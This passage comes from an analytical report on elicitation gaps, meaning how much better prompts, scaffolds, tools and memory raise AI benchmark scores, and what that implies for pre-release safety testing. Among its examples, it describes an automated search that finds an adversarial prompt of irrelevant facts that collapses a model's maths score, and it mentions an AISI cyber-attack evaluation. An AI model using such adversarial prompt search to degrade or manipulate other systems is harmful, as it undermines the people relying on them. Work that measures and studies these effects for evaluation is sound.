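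Greenblatt's method scored 42% on the published puzzles and did as well on the unpublished ones, which suggests that leaked answers don't explain its score. Leaks were a concern because solutions to the published puzzles are on GitHub, where many language models get training data. By contrast, the program that won an ARC contest in 2020 fell from 39% on the published puzzles to 17% on the unpublished ones. The size of the shift is less certain because the leaderboard used only 100 unpublished puzzles, so the starting score of 5% means about five solved. Two more solved at the start would make the log-odds shift 2.3 instead of 2.7, and two fewer would make it 3.2. This pair meets all four conditions, although both scores appeared together, as with SWE-agent.

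In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Jeremy Berman writes that Greenblatt's result made him wonder whether such models could go further. He used an evolutionary search, in which the model produces many candidate solutions and builds on the better ones. By December 2024 he had reached 53.6%, and ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) confirms the score. The two scores are six months apart and come from different people, which is the situation that matters most for pre-release testing. However, Anthropic released an upgraded model in October 2024 that it also called Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Berman used the upgrade rather than the June version, his pair fails the first condition, because some of the 39.6-point gain comes from new weights. Even then, the change of checkpoint seems unlikely to explain most of so large a gain.

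### Pairs from 2025 and 2026

Gains after release are not obviously smaller for models released since then, even though these models already reason at length before they answer, which was part of what Medprompt had added through prompting.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% by itself on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, and 54% with a scaffold from the company Poetiq that has the model repeatedly review and improve its solutions. This is one of the better-supported cases because ARC Prize verified the result with the scaffold, which is open source. Poetiq reported a similar gain for Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task, but the table omits that result because it is self-reported.

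Gemini 3 Pro gained 23 points, but the cost per task rose 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. It is hard to tell from two scores how much of the gain came from clever design and how much from the extra spending, because nobody reports what a simpler method would have achieved for $31. ARC Prize insists on publishing costs because people can "buy" accuracy and "naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science". The gain also may not carry over to other tasks, because the scaffold was specialised, and Chollet and colleagues found that each scaffold of this kind they had seen worked in only one domain.

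The largest gain in points comes from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest with six problems that call for full proofs. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a scaffold that has a model check its proofs and correct them. Three models solved five of the six problems with it:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had scored 31.6%;
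- Grok-4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had scored 21.4%;
- GPT-5, which had scored 38.1%.

The first scores already included a method for boosting performance, so they were not as artificially low as those of GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 were released before the contest, so their training data could not have included the problems, but GPT-5 was released afterwards and its training data might have. The paper argues that GPT-5 had the same possible advantage in the first test, so the rise to 85.7% still shows what the scaffold added. This is mostly right, although a scaffold that makes a model retry and correct its work could also help it reproduce a solution it had partly memorized.

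The contest is a very small benchmark, however, with only six problems, each worth nearly 17 points on the percentage scale. The paper's 85.7% corresponds to 36 of the contest's 42 marks, one more than five perfect solutions would earn. Since all three models ended at the same level, Grok-4, which started lowest, has the largest log-odds shift, at 3.1 compared with 2.3 for GPT-5. The contest had no more problems of moderate difficulty to separate the models, so Grok-4's larger shift doesn't mean it had more hidden ability.

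FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, gives a more carefully controlled result. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a Google system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro that runs several lines of investigation in parallel, requires regular reviews of the work and has its own tools. On Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, the base model scored 19% and the full system scored 48%, or 23 of 48 problems. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and the system's developers never saw the problems or watched it work. No earlier system had solved three of the 23. The system also missed two problems that at least one earlier system had solved, so more elaborate elicitation does not simply add to what was possible before.

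The doubt in this case is about the benchmark. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), Epoch AI announced in May 2026 that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. A corrected version followed in June, with 135 of the 350 problems revised and 12 removed. Both of Gemini's scores are from before the correction, so the pair meets the second condition, but the gain might be different on the corrected problems. If 16 of the 48 problems had wrong answer keys and neither run received credit for any of them, the scores on the remaining 32 would be 28% and 72%, and the log-odds shift would be about 1.9 instead of 1.4. Comparing the base model's score on the old version with the system's score on the corrected version would not meet the second condition.

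The last row of the table shows OpenAI's experiment with two settings on ARC-AGI-3. It meets the conditions, but OpenAI produced both scores and used only the public games.

### When the name stays and the weights change

The second score in such a pair may not be comparable to the first, even when it looks comparable. For example, in AISI's tests in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported 6 of 10 under the same model and test names. The log-odds shift would be 1.25, well within the range of the table, so someone collecting examples of elicitation gaps could easily have added it.

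But AISI itself pointed out that the May result came from the newer checkpoint, so the pair fails the first condition. Someone would have to test both checkpoints the same way to find out whether better elicitation contributed anything.

Luck could also have affected the result, since each checkpoint made only ten attempts. If both had a 45% chance of completing the attack on each attempt, their totals would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence that it was stronger.

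Changed weights can also mislead in the other direction. In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of its reasoning model o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the preview scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the leaderboard's cost limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that the public version was not the one ARC Prize had tested. A gap between the preview's score and the public version's would therefore not show that whoever got the lower score had elicited their model badly.

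Papers can easily prevent confusion about which model they tested by printing its full version name, including the date. Yang and colleagues did this for both models they used, which was enough to identify the models tested on SWE-bench. If the Medprompt paper had done the same, its readers would not have had to wait a year to find out that the model was GPT-4 Turbo. A full version name doesn't help if a company changes the model without changing the name, or stops offering the old version before anyone can test it again.

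### How good the first test was

Several of the first scores were low by design. Nori's team wanted to see what GPT-4 could do "out of the box", ARC Prize wanted plain baselines, and the older SWE-bench set-up was never meant to get the most out of an agent. A company or institute testing for dangerous abilities would normally try harder, at least by giving the model tools and some room to reason. Later gains over that kind of test should be smaller than most of the shifts in the table. The Olympiad pair shows that this is not guaranteed, since the first scores were already achieved with help and the later ones were still far higher.

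None of the eight first scores comes from a government institute's pre-release safety test. The closest example is AISI's check of its own set-up, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI estimates that each of the six longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite would take a human expert more than eight hours. Under the suite's usual token limit, the model solved five of them every time. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI already knew that the limit lowered scores, but readers of a test who didn't know about the same limit would have missed an ability that the model showed reliably.

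## Gains from better prompts

Many of the gains in the retested pairs came from new software or larger budgets as well as new instructions, but changing the prompt alone can raise a score. A language model continues the text it receives, so the wording affects what kind of answer it writes. Solved examples in the prompt show the model the task and what an answer should look like. Other prompts get the model to write out its reasoning first, or to put the answer in a fixed format that the scoring program can read. Researchers usually study these methods alongside majority voting, which was part of Medprompt, although voting changes the number of runs, not the prompt.

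### Step-by-step reasoning in 2022

The standard way to prompt a model for a maths test used to be to show it a handful of questions with their answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a few sentences of working to each answer. They wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight on four of their five sets of word problems.

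A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that large models could reason without the examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write its reasoning. Then they gave that reasoning back to the model with a second prompt asking for the final answer.

The table shows the effect on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that take several steps. Codex was OpenAI's model for writing code.

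| Model | Change to the prompt | Before | After | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Working added to the solved examples | 15.6% | 46.9% | 1.56 |
| Codex | Working added to the solved examples | 19.7% | 63.1% | 1.94 |
| PaLM 540B | Working added to the solved examples | 17.9% | 56.9% | 1.80 |
| GPT-3 | "Let's think step by step", no examples | 10.4% | 40.7% | 1.78 |
| PaLM 540B | "Let's think step by step", no examples | 12.5% | 43.0% | 1.66 |
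| PaLM 540B | "Let's think step by step" and majority voting | 12.5% | 70.1% | 2.80 |

Wei and colleagues also looked into why the working helped, using LaMDA, a Google model that scored 6.5% with plain examples and 14.3% with working. To test whether a longer answer helps simply by giving the model more computation, they replaced the working with a row of dots, and the score was 6.4%. It was 5.4% when the model wrote only an equation and 6.1% when the working came after the answer. So to get the gain, the model had to write the steps in words before it answered.

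The method did little or nothing for easy problems and small models. GPT-3 fell from 90.9% to 88.8% on one-step arithmetic, and from 79.5% to 73.5% on a set of commonsense questions. The smallest version of PaLM fell from 4.9% to 4.1% on GSM8K. Small models tended to write fluent but illogical reasoning.

Prompting stronger models to reason before answering did not always help. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) tested models including GPT-4 on abstract puzzles and found no overall gain from step-by-step prompts. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), GPT-4's ratings matched human judgements less well when it had to give reasons first.

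### Finding the right wording

A tester who writes a poor prompt can wrongly conclude that a model lacks an ability. Wei and colleagues wanted a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them tried and failed to write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that got the model to do it perfectly.

The format of the answer can matter just as much. Kojima and colleagues tested GPT-3 on the yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA. It scored 12.7% with one closing phrase and 54.3% with the phrase "The answer is". Guessing would give about 50%, so the lower score probably reflects answers that the scoring program couldn't read. With step-by-step reasoning, the model scored 54.8% and 52.3% with the same two phrases. Reasoning would therefore appear to raise the score by 42 points if tested with only the first phrase, and to lower it by 2 if tested with only the second.

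A plain prompt can also affect which tasks people think are hard for a model. In 2022, Suzgun and colleagues introduced BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks from a collection of more than 200. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they left out every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater. GPT-3 and PaLM were among the models that fell short of the average rater when asked directly. Suzgun and colleagues then examined whether step-by-step prompts would change the result. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) cites their work as evidence that testing a model with a single fixed prompt can underestimate its ability.

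However, some of this benchmark's problems have shortcuts, so gains on it warrant some caution. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduces a harder successor, gives the example of naming shapes from drawing commands, where the answer is "triangle" whenever there are three commands of a certain type. A better prompt could help a model find such a pattern without making it better at geometry.

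### Models trained to reason

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from September 2024, reasons without being told to. Nori and colleagues tested it on medical questions to find out which parts of Medprompt were still useful. With a plain prompt and no examples, o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4 Turbo with full Medprompt.

In tests that ran each prompt three times, five solved examples significantly lowered o1-preview's score on MedQA, and examples were neutral or harmful on average across all the benchmarks. A more detailed description of the task helped slightly. Only majority voting clearly improved scores on every benchmark, but with five votes per question, the MedQA test cost about $500, roughly ten times as much as Medprompt with GPT-4o.

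These effects may be small partly because MedQA left little room for improvement. A model that scores 96% misses only about 50 of the 1,273 questions, and some questions in the set have wrong or ambiguous answers. Memorisation is less likely to explain the high score, since o1-preview also got 98.2% on a Japanese medical exam held after its training data ended.

The prompt's wording could still change how long o1-preview reasoned. One prompt described an emergency and asked for the quickest possible answer. Another told the model to take its time and added, "I will be very sad if you answer quickly and get it wrong." The second prompt produced much more reasoning, and accuracy tended to rise with the amount of reasoning.

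In a broader comparison, Aali and colleagues tested six models on seven benchmarks, mostly of science, maths and medicine. Only one of the models, o3-mini, was a reasoning model. The baseline prompt came from HELM, a framework for comparing language models, and included no solved examples or request for reasoning. The table gives each model's average score with that prompt, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with the better of two automated prompting methods.

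| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step instruction | Automated search | Log-odds shift from the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% | 0.20 |
| o3-mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.1% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% | 0.45 |

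o3-mini's small gain came from the prompt's layout, not from the instruction to reason. Its best average, 73.2%, came with a prompt that kept HELM's instruction and only laid it out differently. On GPQA's science questions, the new layout raised its score from 57.6% to 66.6%, and asking for step-by-step reasoning did not raise it further.

On MedCalc-Bench, which tests calculations based on patients' notes, o3-mini scored about 34% with every prompt, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 21.0% with the plain prompt to 35.3% when prompted to reason. Nearly all of o3-mini's lead with the plain prompt came from reasoning without being prompted to. Aali and colleagues limited answers to fewer than 200 tokens, so the other models might have gained more with a higher limit.

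Simpler changes to a prompt's wording are unreliable. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 1* that politeness sometimes improved a model's answers and sometimes made them worse. Restricting how the model could answer also had mixed effects. They concluded that it is hard to predict whether a given approach will help on a particular question.

### Automated prompt search

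A program can try many prompt wordings when nobody can predict which will work. *DSPy* (2023), a software framework based on this idea, treats prompting as an optimisation problem and replaces hand-written prompts with components that a program can adjust.

Both automated methods in the comparison of six models use DSPy. One searches for the best set of solved examples, and the other, MIPROv2, also rewrites the instructions. Both take their examples from training questions and pick the prompt that scores best on separate validation questions, so neither uses the test questions. The most expensive search cost less than $10.

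On average, the models scored 60.5% with the plain prompt, 66.2% with the step-by-step instruction and 66.3% with automated search, so the search would have added almost nothing for a tester who had already asked for reasoning. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, searching with MIPROv2 even lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 64.7% to 56.5%. MIPROv2 had only 35 validation questions for choosing a prompt.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, report much larger gains from a newer method. GEPA changes only the instructions. It repeats the following steps until it has used up its budget:

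1. Run the current prompt on a few training tasks and record the model's reasoning, its output and any feedback, such as error messages.
2. Show this record to a language model and ask it to work out what went wrong and rewrite the instructions.
3. Run the new prompt on the same tasks, and if it does better, score it on the validation tasks.
4. Pick the next prompt to revise from those that have the best score on at least one validation task.

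During its search, GEPA keeps a prompt that is good at one unusual kind of problem, even if the prompt's average score is low. At the end, it selects the prompt with the highest validation average.

On unseen test questions from six benchmarks, prompts written by GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, from 53.0% to 65.2%, while prompts from MIPROv2 raised it to 58.7%. For the open model Qwen3 8B, the average rose from 45.2% to 54.9% with GEPA and 47.8% with MIPROv2. The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points, so someone could develop a prompt on a free model and use it on a commercial one.

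The starting prompts probably explain much of the difference between these gains and those in the six-model comparison. GPT-4.1 mini's largest gain, from 38% to 69%, was on HotpotQA, where a system has to search for documents twice before it answers. Without HotpotQA, its average gain would be about 8 points instead of 12. The original prompt for the second search was only "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's version added that the second search should find what the first had missed, and included advice on how to do that. A careful person might have written some of this at the start. Agrawal and colleagues compare GEPA mainly with other automated methods, so their results don't show how much it would add to a good hand-written prompt.

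People may still be able to improve the results of automated prompt search. In a case study in *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, combining automated search with human revision gave the best results.

A tester needs a prompt that works on unseen questions, but an attacker may need to solve only one problem. Agrawal and colleagues tested a similar case with a harmless task, writing efficient code for a specialised AMD chip. They ran GEPA directly on the problems they wanted to solve. GPT-4o's code used 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average after up to ten rounds of correction, and 30.5% with GEPA. This is weak evidence about performance on new problems, but it matters for an actor who can check automatically whether an attempt has worked.

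### How much prompts still add

The log-odds shift from step-by-step prompting was between about 1.6 and 1.9 for the large models in 2022, and 0.09 for o3-mini. The figures come from different benchmarks, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the drop is consistent with how training changed in between. Developers trained models to reason step by step without being prompted, and by late 2024 OpenAI was advising users not to give o1 explicit step-by-step instructions. Adding the 2022 gain to a reasoning model's score would count the same improvement twice.

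A bad prompt can still ruin a reasoning model's score. In an extreme case, Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA in reverse, to search for a prompt that would make GPT-5 mini fail. The prompt it found kept the original instructions but added irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. On 30 competition maths problems, the model's score fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because it copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in.

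The 2022 results are a better guide to gains from methods that nobody has thought of yet. A tester following normal practice would have given GPT-3 eight solved examples and recorded 15.6% on GSM8K. The same model could reach 46.9% with a few sentences of working in each example, but the tester could not have learned this from the first result.

Most changes of wording help far less than step-by-step reasoning, which became famous because it worked unusually well. Even that method mainly helped large models on problems with several steps. A shift of 1.6 to 1.9 is better read as what an exceptional discovery can add on the tasks that suit it than as the gain to expect from every new method.

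## Gains from scaffolds and tools

A prompt affects how a model starts a task, while the scaffold determines what it can do next, such as look something up, run its own code or go back to earlier notes. Scaffolds produced most of the gains in the retested pairs. But some elaborate scaffolds, including two commercial products, have performed no measurably better than a simple one.

### From a simple loop to several agents

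Most agents use some version of a loop called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting":

1. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools.
2. The model writes some reasoning and asks for a tool, for example by giving a command to run.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the record.
4. The model reads the longer record and chooses its next action, until it submits an answer or runs out of budget.

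The loop lets a model correct its mistakes. If a program crashes, the error message goes into the record and the model can fix the bug in its next step. A model without tools has to get the program right on the first try.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a scaffold of about this complexity in their study on forecasting agents' abilities. The model had a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. When the record grew too long for the model to read, the scaffold deleted the oldest messages but kept the instructions.

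More complex scaffolds add steps to the loop or change what the model remembers. In a planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a plan without access to tools, then follows it in a new conversation. Triframe, one of the two scaffolds METR uses most, compares several options before every action. An adviser suggests a strategy, several copies of the model each propose an action, and other copies rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated one.

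Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, has a simple main loop, but the model can start sub-agents, which are copies of itself with a narrower job, such as searching a large codebase. OpenAI's Codex is closer to ReAct. Both products give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

### Three scaffolds on the same questions

GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with 466 questions that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Jason Starace, an independent researcher, tested five models on 139 of the easy and medium-difficulty questions, with three attempts at each. He used three scaffolds: ReAct, one with a planner followed by an executor, and one with a planner, an actor and a rater. The rater checks the actor's answer and can send the work back to the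 planner.

The table shows the share of correct answers on the harder of the two levels, which has 86 questions. The first four columns of figures exclude runs interrupted by a software fault.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor | Largest gap in points | Largest gap if interrupted runs count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 | 20 |
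| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 6 |

Opus 4.7 looks far weaker than GPT-5.5 with ReAct but stronger with the rater. The richer scaffolds also used fewer tool calls. On these questions, the models made 22 calls per attempt on average with ReAct and about 6 with the planner-then-executor scaffold. When a tool call failed partway through, they reached the right answer in 38% of attempts with ReAct and in more than half with either of the other scaffolds.

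However, the comparison behind Opus's 28-point gap has a serious weakness. Starace ran ReAct unmodified from a public testing package, which gives the model a web browser that it operates page by page. The other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor instead, so any comparison with ReAct combines the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. Because Opus scored about the same with those two scaffolds, nearly all of its gap could come from having a search tool.

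The structure of a scaffold can still matter a great deal. Haiku's 26-point gap is between the two scaffolds with identical tools. Gemini, however, did 11 points better with the planner-then-executor scaffold than with the rater, and no scaffold was best for every model.

The interrupted runs add more uncertainty. Partway through the study, Anthropic's service began to return an error code that its own software library could not read. This interrupted 314 runs, all on Claude models with the two richer scaffolds. Excluding these runs assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest, while counting them as wrong assumes that all would have failed. The true gap for Opus lies between 14 and 28 points if the interrupted runs involved somewhat harder questions, which seems possible because the fault arose when a model fetched web pages.

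Starace also switched off the models' reasoning modes because their cost had been hard to predict in a trial run. A model that reasons at length before it acts may already do much of what a separate planning step adds, so the gaps between scaffolds could be smaller in normal use. Even if the three scaffolds were equally good, chance variation in their scores would make the largest difference between them positive. For GPT-5.5, no difference between any two scaffolds was statistically distinguishable from zero.

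### Results across eight benchmarks

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked at a wider range of tasks. They used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost for 18 models on eight benchmarks. The leaderboard typically runs each model both in a scaffold designed for the benchmark and in a general-purpose one, where the model takes every action by writing Python code.

Most of the specialised scaffolds raised accuracy, though some did so by using many more tokens. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that has the model debug its own programs tended to make models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, switching to a specialised research scaffold helped some models and harmed others. The largest cost reduction, about a hundredfold at equal accuracy, was on CORE-Bench Hard, where models have to reproduce the results of published research. Gundlach and colleagues estimate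 that AI progress cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold reduction equals about two years of progress.

Their finding that scaffolds explain more of the variation than models comes from a regression. They first predicted each score from the benchmark and the price of the run, which accounted for about half of the variation. Adding the scaffold's identity then improved the prediction more than adding the model's. This result depends on which models the leaderboard included. All 18 were at or near the frontier when they came out, and model identity would probably have explained more of the variation in a set that ranged from very weak to very strong models.

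The gains also depend on the general-purpose scaffold used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues note that many specialised scaffolds would show much larger gains over a baseline without tools. The specialised scaffolds may also be too closely tailored to their own benchmarks to work elsewhere. Claude Opus carried out the analysis under the researchers' direction, and they call it a "first pass".

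Scaffolds can change models' rankings as well as their scores. Gundlach and colleagues found that rankings shifted substantially between scaffolds on most of the eight benchmarks. They advise anyone who wants to know a model's maximum ability to run it in several scaffolds and take the best result. This is sensible for safety testing, although the best of several noisy scores will be slightly too high.

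### A forecast of the gap

Pimpale's team accounted for the size of the elicitation gap in a forecast. Replacing their simple scaffold with the best public one raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified from 33% to 62.2%. The better scaffolds usually gave the model more tools or more computation, and their developers had often written instructions for this benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the bug and testing the fix. The 29-point difference therefore reflects extra computation and tailoring to the benchmark as well as scaffold design.

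Pimpale and colleagues then made two forecasts. They predicted how highly people would rate future models in a public contest between chatbots, and used an S-shaped curve to turn those ratings into benchmark scores. The low-elicitation forecast used only results from their own scaffold, while the high-elicitation forecast also used the best public results.

| Forecast for January 2026 | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
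|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench, a set of hacking tasks | 55% | 66% |

The low forecast for SWE-bench Verified was much too low. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, solved about 67% with a minimal scaffold whose only tool was a command line. The high forecast was somewhat too high, since Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Even though these two results come from different models, they are only 14 points apart, less than half the 33-point gap between the forecasts.

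The likely reason is that developers trained newer models to work as coding agents, so even a simple scaffold got good results from them. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out the new reasoning models and might be too cautious. They had also suggested that the gap on Cybench was narrow because few people had tried to raise scores on it. If so, a small gap between public results doesn't show that a model has little left to elicit.

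### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

Critics of METR's time horizons have objected that METR measures them with its own scaffolds. Anthropic and OpenAI have worked extensively on Claude Code and Codex, and can tune their models and products to work together. Many programmers felt that AI coding improved abruptly in late 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 was released alongside a major update to Claude Code. If the product caused part of that improvement, METR's figures would understate what people can already do.

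METR responded in February 2026 with an experiment that compared the time horizons of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with earlier results for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. METR used a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and repeats the calculation, to check whether the differences could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so the evidence leaned towards Triframe, METR's own scaffold, but the difference was not statistically significant.

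To find faults that might have held the products back, the researcher read transcripts of tasks where Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's scaffold. The scoring program had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and the scores include corrections for this. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code seemed to be still improving when it reached its token limit, but quadrupling the limit barely changed its time horizon.

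The transcripts suggest why the products had no advantage. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by reporting to a user who wasn't there, for instance by offering to save its changes. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it progresses, whereas METR's tasks leave the model to work alone.

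This explanation also supports part of the critics' case. A programmer who redirects Claude Code every few minutes may well benefit from features that do nothing for a model working alone, and METR's test could not detect that benefit. METR also thinks small changes, such as telling the model not to give up early, might make the products moderately better at METR's tasks. A near tie doesn't show that two scaffolds are equally good, and the bootstrap percentages don't measure how large a difference the test could have missed.

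Critics could also object that METR tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI made for Codex. METR doubts that this version would more than double the time horizon. It had also tried Codex with a later model of this kind, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and seen no major improvement. METR's choice of scaffold probably doesn't badly distort its measurements of unassisted work, but the critics may be right about what a model and a programmer can do together.

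Claude Code did look exceptionally good on CORE-Bench Hard in the analysis by Gundlach and colleagues. They suggest that Anthropic may gain from training its models inside Claude Code, though they could not show that it does. Their finding is compatible with METR's because the two groups compared Claude Code with different scaffolds. Gundlach's team used a general scaffold that requires the model to write Python for every action, while METR used a loop that already suited its tasks.

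A few other comparisons also found small effects. Among the three open-source scaffolds tested on Terminal-Bench Pro, the choice of scaffold changed the success rate by at most 8 points. Starace cites a much larger study by David Gringras, which tested six models on safety benchmarks and found that scaffolds made little difference to measured safety when the question format stayed the same.

### What a model remembers

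With different memory management, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to as much as 99.9%. TNW notes that ARC Prize published both results on the day Astra launched, so the gain did not come from techniques that users discovered later.

The standard software carries forward only the notes the model writes. ARC Prize found that Astra reduced an unfamiliar game to a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. If the software discards the reasoning that produced those rules, the model has to recover them from its notes.

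OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning still in the record, so the standard software put Astra in conditions unlike those in its training. Astra's gain came from restoring its usual conditions, not from a new strategy. A tester who builds one plain scaffold for every company's models can easily remove such conditions without noticing.

### Do stronger models gain less?

Earlier scaffolds made models plan, check their work and try again. Developers now train models to do these things unprompted, so gains from scaffolds may shrink as models improve. But a stronger model may make better use of a search engine or a long memory.

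Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, found smaller gains for the stronger of two models. They had AI models write scaffolds for other models. Each builder received a small sample of questions from four benchmarks on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. It could test and revise its scaffold on the sample before the researchers scored it on 3,900 questions. Five builders wrote scaffolds for both GPT-5.4-mini and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, with these average results:

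| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini, before and after | Gemini 3.5 Flash, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50% to 89% | 49% to 92% |
| Hi-ToM | 57% to 73% | 82% to 77% |
| MMToM-QA | 41% to 70% | 75% to 84% |
| MuMA-ToM | 47% to 71% | 98% to 96% |
| Average | 49% to 75% | 76% to 87% |

GPT-5.4-mini gained 26 points and Gemini gained 11. Qian and colleagues attribute the difference to headroom, the share of questions a model gets wrong without the scaffold. Headroom and gain correlated at 0.75 across all their combinations of builder, model and benchmark. Every builder also made Gemini worse on at least one benchmark, usually one where it already did well, but none made GPT-5.4-mini worse on any.

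Some of this correlation arises because a model that starts at 98% can gain at most 2 points. The two models are much closer when gains are measured as the share of errors the scaffolds removed, which was 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for Gemini. On BigToM, where both models started at about 50%, the stronger one gained slightly more. The study is better evidence that gains depend on the starting score than that they depend on the model's strength.

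It is also unclear how much of the gain reflects the models' own hidden ability. Many of the scaffolds contained ordinary programs that answered questions without calling the model. In the GPT-5.4-mini runs for which Qian's team kept this information, such programs answered about 94% of the BigToM questions on average. In one run, they answered almost all 3,900 questions across the four benchmarks, so the score of 88% mostly measured how well Claude Opus 4.7, which built the scaffold, could write code. GPT-5.4-mini gained 17 to 22 points when it built its own scaffold, so at least that much was possible without help from a stronger model.

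Starace predicted before his experiment that frontier models would show smaller gaps than weaker ones. Excluding interrupted runs, this held for the Claude models on the easier GAIA questions, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on the harder questions Opus had the largest gap, and Starace rejected his prediction. Opus also had the largest log-odds shift, at 1.40 compared with 1.15 for Haiku, so the result isn't due to measuring the gap in percentage points.

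The tools explain much of it. Between the two scaffolds with identical tools, the difference on the harder questions shrank from 26 points for Haiku to 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus, as Starace had expected. The pattern doesn't fully hold for other companies' models, since the difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 11 points. But the evidence that the strongest Claude model gains most comes entirely from comparisons with ReAct, where the tools changed too.

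The gap for Opus still matters to testers. A tester who used the public package unmodified would have recorded 56% for a model that could score about 84% with a search tool and a better loop. A stronger model may need less help with planning, but it still needs a suitable tool to find a web page.

Opus gained so little on the easier questions because it already answered 83% of them correctly with ReAct, and many of its remaining errors may not have been fixable by any scaffold. On the harder questions it started at 56%, so a better scaffold had far more errors to correct. Two testers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model by choosing questions of different difficulty.

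The stronger model also gained more on ARC-AGI-3. Better memory management added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score and 36 to Astra's at maximum reasoning, even though Astra had much less room to improve. The comparison is loose because OpenAI tested Sol on the public games, whereas ARC Prize tested Astra on unpublished ones. Still, the result fits the idea that better memory helps a model more if it can work out what to remember.

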